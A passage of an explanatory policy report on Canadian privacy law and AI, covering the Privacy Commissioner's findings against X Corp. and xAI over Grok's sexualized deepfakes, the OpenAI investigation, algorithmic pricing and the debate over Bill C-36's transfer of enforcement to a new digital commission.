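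The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada answered no to both questions on June 11, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Two of its legal conclusions could matter well beyond Grok. First, a deepfake of an identifiable person is that person's personal information even though what it depicts is false. Second, the companies cannot shift responsibility to the users who type the prompts, because they built the tool, host it and offer it commercially.

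The OPC also found the companies' privacy impact assessments poor. X Corp. had assessed an earlier image model but did not assess the new one until March 2026, months after the scandal. xAI had rated the periodic creation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk, and had not separately assessed the Grok account that posts its pictures publicly on X, where most of the problems occurred. These failures are good evidence for Dufresne's view that companies should be required to build in privacy from the start, but they also show that an assessment achieves little if the company underestimates the danger.

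X Corp. and xAI disagreed with the findings but accepted four of the five recommendations. They agreed to:

- adopt a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products;
- pay for annual independent audits of Grok's safeguards;
- monitor proactively for deepfakes that get past those safeguards;
- report on planned improvements, such as clearer warnings to users.

X Corp. and xAI refused the most urgent recommendation, to suspend Grok's image tool until they could prove its safeguards worked. They said their new measures made a suspension unnecessary. X Corp. reported that violations had fallen by about half, but the OPC could not tell how many there had been to begin with, and xAI supplied no figures for the separate Grok app. The OPC therefore declared the matter unresolved. "They've not accepted to do this and I can't force them to do it," Dufresne said, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's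 *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). He used the case to call for fines and binding orders.

### Does the present law work on AI?

The two cases show that PIPEDA, a law from 2000, can apply to AI. The OPC applied the law's general rules on consent and appropriate purposes to scraped training data and deepfakes, neither of which Parliament had in mind, and to American companies. OpenAI argued that it had no physical presence in Canada at the relevant time, but the regulators responded that offering the service to Canadians and using their data was a sufficient connection.

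It is less certain that the law changes companies' conduct. OpenAI says it made many of its changes during the investigation, but AI companies replace old models anyway, and a search feature has obvious commercial value. The filter for personal information and the notice to users more plausibly resulted from the investigation. xAI introduced its first restrictions on Grok on January 8 and 14, before Dufresne announced his investigation, so public outrage probably influenced the company more than he did at that stage. The audits and quarterly reports came later, in response to his office.

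The companies mostly agreed to measures that left their products running, but they refused the one recommendation that would have taken a popular feature offline. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, though this is the result one would expect when a regulator has to rely on persuasion.

Slow investigations are a separate problem from weak powers. The OpenAI investigation took three years and one month, although PIPEDA sets a one-year deadline, and both models were no longer available by the time it ended. The Grok investigation, under the same law, took less than five months. It addressed a narrower question and involved only one regulator, which suggests that the OPC can move much faster when it limits its scope. Even so, the images had already spread, and the finding did not shut down the tool.

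The Commissioner's remaining option is to go to court, which is slow. In 2024 the OPC found that Aylo, the operator of Pornhub, had not made reasonable efforts to get consent from everyone in its videos. The OPC asked the Federal Court for an order in February 2025, and Aylo didn't file its evidence until that September. The OPC's case against Facebook began with findings in 2019 and reached the Supreme Court in March 2026, a period in which an AI company could release several generations of models.

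### A newer practice: algorithmic pricing

Dufresne has a chance to act earlier on algorithmic pricing, in which software sets prices automatically. He testified about it to the House ethics committee on November 23, 2026, focusing on personalized pricing, where a company uses information about a person or group to tailor the price they see. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026), he first said that PIPEDA already requires an appropriate purpose, meaningful consent and openness. He then announced a public consultation, to be followed by guidance in the new year.

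Dufresne has emphasized transparency, and wants companies to warn people when they target them with surveillance pricing (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner calls for transparency on surveillance pricing*, The Canadian Press). A warning would help shoppers who can go elsewhere, but it would not settle whether some personalized prices are inappropriate even when disclosed, such as a higher fare for someone whose data suggests an emergency. PIPEDA's reasonable-person test, which the OPC used against Grok, could support a limit on such prices, and the guidance will be more useful if it specifies that limit.

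Guidance in the new year would be fast by the OPC's standards. It began consulting on online age checks in June 2024 and published its guidance in May 2026. It began consulting on a children's privacy code in May 2025, and a year later it had published only a summary of the responses.

A week after Dufresne's testimony, Air Canada, Ticketmaster, Amazon and Walmart told the same committee that they do not use algorithmic pricing, according to Noovo Info's *Air Canada, Ticketmaster, Amazon et Walmart nient recourir à la tarification algorithmique* (2026). A shopper who sees only one price cannot check this. The OPC could, by compelling the companies to produce their records, but it would first have to open an investigation.

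## The dispute over who should enforce privacy law

On June 15, 2026, four days after Dufresne published his findings on Grok, the government introduced Bill C-36. The bill would create the order-making power he lacked but give it to a new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. Most participants in the dispute that followed want stronger enforcement but disagree about whether it should stay with the Privacy Commissioner, an Agent of Parliament.

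### What Bill C-36 would change

The bill is the third attempt in six years to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), a law-firm bulletin. It would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which would still rely mainly on consent. The purpose clause in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) recognizes a "fundamental right of privacy", as Dufresne had asked, and also organizations' need to use personal information for appropriate purposes. The clause does not establish which should prevail if the two conflict.

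Several provisions would affect AI. Personal information would include anything a company infers about a person, such as a health condition that a model predicts from shopping habits. Companies could use de-identified information for internal research and development without consent, which could cover training a model on customer records with the names removed. They could also re-identify people to test such a model for fairness and accuracy.

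A broader exception would let a company collect, use or disclose information without consent for an activity in which it has a "legitimate interest". The company would first have to carry out a privacy impact assessment and take reasonable steps to reduce the harms it found. The exception would apply only if the company's interest outweighed any foreseeable harm to the individual, a reasonable person would expect the activity, and the purpose was not to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions.

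Teresa Scassa had criticized the OPC for interpreting implied consent too broadly for this purpose in the OpenAI case, and the bill would replace that approach with explicit conditions. An AI developer that scrapes websites might still not meet them, given what the regulators found about forum users' expectations. A separate exception covers only the kinds of publicly available information that regulations specify, so the government could later expand developers' access to web data without going back to Parliament.

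The assessment requirement is narrower than the one the OPC sought in 2023, which would have covered all high-risk activities. Under the legitimate-interest clause, a lender whose customers had consented to automated scoring would not need an assessment.

The bill would also require organizations to disclose their use of automated decision systems and explain the results, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada's federal private-sector privacy law*. The definition covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, so the rules would apply even if an employee approved the system's recommendation.

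Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that the new bill, unlike Bill C-27, contains no separate AI act. This follows from "AI for All", the national AI strategy the government released shortly before. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the strategy favours targeted laws, including privacy reform, over a general AI statute. Privacy law would thus become one of the main federal controls on companies' use of AI. Dufresne had argued for something close to this, but his office would no longer enforce that law.

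### Orders, penalties and timing

Cabinet would designate one of the commission's five members as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), which assesses the bill against the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the new commissioner would investigate complaints and could issue a notice of contravention that proposes an order or a penalty. A company that receives a notice could ask the commission to review it, and could appeal certain decisions, including orders and penalties, to the Federal Court.

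| | OPC under PIPEDA | Proposed commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the privacy commissioner | Both Houses approve the appointment | Cabinet designates a member |
| Binding orders | Only the Federal Court can issue them | Yes |
| Maximum administrative penalty | None | $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater |
| Other main responsibility | Privacy in federal institutions | Online safety |

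Courts could impose fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, for certain offences (Gowling WLG). These include knowingly breaking specific obligations or defying a commission order. The bill also provides for interim orders, which could have mattered in a case as fast-moving as Grok's.

The commission cannot exist until Parliament passes Bill C-34, the online safety bill that creates it. C-34 would also ban social media accounts for children under 16. In November the House heritage committee was preparing to hold at least 16 hours of hearings on it, according to the law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*

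Bill C-36 was further behind. Parliament's official record of the bill, *C-36*, showed no second-reading debate by late July, and Parliament still listed it at second reading in late August. Rijo (2026) reported on September 19, in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, that the bill's fate depended on the fall session.

The bill doesn't set a start date, so cabinet would choose one. Officials said the commission could take up to 18 months to set up after royal assent, and that Dufresne's office and PIPEDA would remain in place during a phased transition (BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"*). If Parliament passed both bills in mid-2027, the commission could open as late as the end of 2028, six months before Dufresne's term ends.

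### The case for a single regulator

AI minister Evan Solomon, who introduced Bill C-36, presents privacy as a foundation for trust and AI innovation. Dufresne makes nearly the same argument, which does not settle who should enforce the law. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's new privacy regulator* reports that the government chose the commission because it wants consistent rules on age checks, deepfakes and children's safety, all of which involve both online harm and personal information.

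Grok's sexualized deepfakes, for example, were both harmful content and a misuse of people's images, but the OPC could examine them only under privacy law. A combined regulator could investigate both problems at once. It could also resolve conflicts between its own rules, such as those between a duty to check users' ages and a duty to collect as little information about them as possible.

Another advantage of a commission with several members is that one can investigate while others review the result, which matters now that large penalties are involved. Bill C-27 would have needed a separate tribunal for this. The separation would be only partial, because the reviewers and the investigator would be colleagues on a small body.

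### The case for keeping the Commissioner

The critics would give the new powers to Canada's existing regulator. David Loukidelis, British Columbia's privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010, considers the transfer unnecessarily risky. He discussed it in July on *David Loukidelis on Why Stripping Privacy Enforcement from Canada's Privacy Commissioner*, an episode of Geist's Law Bytes podcast. His view carries weight because he enforced privacy law against both public bodies and companies, a combination the federal bill would end.

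In *Fix Bill C-36*, the digital rights group OpenMedia blames Canada's weak enforcement on the Commissioner's limited powers rather than the quality of the office's work. The Grok case supports this view, but the OpenAI case supports it less well because the power to impose fines might not have sped up that three-year investigation.

Some practitioners share the critics' concerns. Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer at Gowling WLG, warned in Canadian Lawyer's *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul* (2026) that the "super regulator" would be closer to government and would have to rebuild 25 years of expertise. Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*, however, reported that some experts praised the plan while others had concerns.

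Dufresne has been more reserved than any of them. In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), published the day the bill appeared, he called it "a pivotal step for privacy in Canada". He welcomed the fundamental right, the recognition of children's best interests, the impact assessments and the stronger enforcement powers. He noted the transfer without supporting or opposing it, and said he would give Parliament his recommendations after studying the bill. At his confirmation hearing, he had also left the choice of enforcer to Parliament.

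### Independence from cabinet

Michael Geist (2026), in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, calls the transfer a serious downgrade in independence. An Agent of Parliament exists to hold the government to account. Cabinet would appoint all five members of the new commission and would have to approve anyone who filled in as privacy commissioner for more than 90 days.

OpenMedia particularly objects that the commission would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for promoting AI adoption. Under Bill C-36, cabinet could assign the new privacy law to any minister, so Solomon might not keep the role. But whoever held it would have some influence over enforcement. The commission would have to consult the minister when it wrote guidance on when to open investigations, how to handle complaints and how to apply penalties. The minister could also ask it for research and guidance for companies.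 The duty to consult would not give the minister control, but Dufresne's office has no comparable duty to consult a minister about how it investigates companies.

The government could reply that cabinet also appoints the heads of Canada's competition and broadcasting regulators, and that independence matters most when a regulator investigates the government. Dufresne's office would still handle those investigations. The reply is reasonable for a dispute between a shop and its customers.

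It works less well when the government wants information that a company holds. Like PIPEDA, the bill would let companies disclose personal information to police or national security agencies without the person's knowledge in some circumstances. If an AI company gave the police a user's conversations, the new commission would judge whether the company had acted lawfully. Cabinet, which would have chosen the commission's members, might have a direct interest in the decision.

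Independence also affects trade. The European Union currently treats Canada's private-sector law as adequate, which makes it easier for European companies to send personal data to Canada. Geist asks whether transferring enforcement would put that status at risk, since the EU expects an independent data protection authority. OpenMedia points out that under European law such authorities may not take instructions from their own governments. That standard covers how an authority operates as well as who appoints it, so cabinet appointments alone may not decide the matter. The duty to consult the minister on enforcement guidance would probably draw more scrutiny.

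### Weighing innovation against privacy

OpenMedia calls clause 77 the worst part of the bill. It argues that the commission would have to consider economic growth, competition and innovation before opening an investigation or taking action, and would face pressure to ignore violations when enforcement might hurt business.

The bill's text partly supports this reading. The commission would have to consider all relevant factors, including innovation where applicable, whenever it used its powers. Clause 86 imposes the same duty on the privacy commissioner, who would run the investigations. But the list of factors also includes the purpose of the Act, the sensitivity of the information and the best interests of children. The list does not rank these factors or require the regulator to drop a case because enforcement would be expensive for a company.

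The clause could still matter in a close case. If the new commissioner ordered a company to take an AI image tool offline, as Dufresne wanted xAI to do, the company could argue on review that the commissioner had given too little weight to innovation, and the commissioner would have to respond. Amending the bill to say that privacy should prevail in an unavoidable conflict, which was the OPC's position in 2023, would address much of OpenMedia's objection whether or not the transfer went ahead.

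Other concessions to business are easier to defend. Companies could ask the commission for advice on their privacy programs, and the commissioner could not use what they disclosed to open an investigation or audit unless they wilfully disregarded the recommended corrective measures. This protection might encourage companies to seek advice early, which few do now.

### One regulator or two

Geist found no comparable democracy where the online harms regulator also enforces private-sector privacy law. EU countries must have an independent data protection authority, and each has a separate coordinator for online services. Britain divides the work between the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the two issue joint statements where their work overlaps. Australia's privacy and online safety regulators signed an agreement in April 2026 to coordinate on age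 checks and platform safety.

These examples show that separate regulators can cooperate on the issues the government cites as reasons to merge them. Canada already has a forum of digital regulators for this purpose. The examples don't show that a combined regulator would do worse, because none of these countries has tried one.

The more persuasive objection is the commission's workload. Geist notes that it would have to administer the social media ban, set standards for age checks and police several kinds of harmful content. It would also oversee privacy at banks, airlines, insurers and retailers, most of which have little to do with social media. The OPC already struggles to process PIPEDA complaints on time.

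Only two of the five members would have to work on privacy, and one of those could keep other duties. The other members, who would mainly work on online content, might also review privacy penalties. The commission could hire enough specialized staff to handle the work, but members under public pressure over children's safety might still give privacy less attention.

Bill C-34 would require the commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner on technologies for checking users' ages, which can involve collecting identity documents or face scans. Bill C-36 would later repeal that duty, according to Geist. The commission would then set the rules for age checks and decide whether those checks violated privacy, with no outside privacy regulator to consult. This arrangement would provide the consistency the government wants but remove an independent second opinion.

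### Starting again

Geist (2026) argued three days after the bill appeared that it would update the law "for 2030 or later" instead of 2027, because the new regulator would take years to establish. If Parliament acts quickly, the officials' estimate implies an earlier date. But the commission might not be ready to investigate an AI developer as soon as it is set up, since this work was slow even for the OPC's experienced staff.

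During the transition, the OPC would have to keep investigating companies under a law Parliament had decided to replace. Some staff might leave, and some companies might delay changes until they knew what the new regulator wanted. Generous transfers of staff and files would reduce both risks. The bill's one general transitional clause is headed "Regulations", so much of the transition may depend on rules the government writes later.

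The change of regulator matters for unfinished AI work. If OpenAI's quarterly reports and the annual audits of Grok are still due when the commission takes over, someone will have to check them, preferably people who understand the original cases. The new regulator would also need to rebuild relations with the provinces. Bill C-36 would allow agreements with them on shared complaints, so joint investigations like the OpenAI one could continue.

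### What the OPC would keep

The OPC would still oversee federal institutions under the Privacy Act, but it would lose its oversight of businesses, which accounts for almost half of its current complaints. Canadians seem to think this oversight needs more attention, since 62% believe that the federal government respects their privacy, compared with 40% for businesses.

The remaining law overseen by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada is also due for reform. On August 5, 2026, Dufresne responded to a consultation by the Treasury Board Secretariat, the department that manages federal administration. His office asked for mandatory impact assessments when institutions use high-impact AI systems or train AI models on personal information. It also wanted the law to require that any collection of personal information be necessary and proportionate. The law now requires only that the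 information relate directly to a program. The office supported plans to tell people when automated systems help make decisions about them, so that they can ask for corrections or a review.

The submission also shows how private-sector cases can inform the OPC's work on government. When the Treasury Board Secretariat suggested that publicly available information might need fewer safeguards, Dufresne's office cited its findings about the sensitive material in OpenAI's training data. After the transfer, the office could still read the commission's published findings, but it would no longer have investigators who had worked on such cases.

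The government proposed moving people's requests for their own information from the Privacy Act to the Access to Information Act, which a different commissioner oversees. Dufresne was much more direct about this division of responsibilities than he had been about Bill C-36. The OPC objected that people would have to deal with "two laws and two regulators", and said this could weaken a fundamental right. It recommended a cooperation agreement between the existing offices instead.

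The argument does not fully apply to Bill C-36, which would divide privacy oversight between one regulator for companies and another for government. Someone with a complaint about a bank would still go to one regulator. But if a department used a commercial AI system, the OPC would oversee the department and the commission would oversee the supplier. The two regulators would need to share evidence, but the bill's clause on cooperation agreements names the competition commissioner and the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, and would cover the Privacy Commissioner only if regulations added him.

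The transfer would also make gaps in the Privacy Act more serious. The OPC asked for an explicit mandate under that Act to conduct research and educate the public, and for more freedom to speak publicly about its cases. It can currently publish what it learns about a federal institution only through reports to Parliament, while PIPEDA does not restrict its findings about companies in this way.

Dufresne still wants the power to issue binding orders, which the government's proposal would not give him. The proposal would let him require an institution to publish a plan for fixing a violation, but the institution would decide what to include and by when. If it failed to carry out the plan, he could refer the matter to court. The OPC warned that this could replace "one non-binding mechanism with another". If Parliament adopted both reforms as proposed, a company that misused personal information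 in an AI system could face a penalty of 3% of its global revenue, while a department that did the same would write its own corrective plan.
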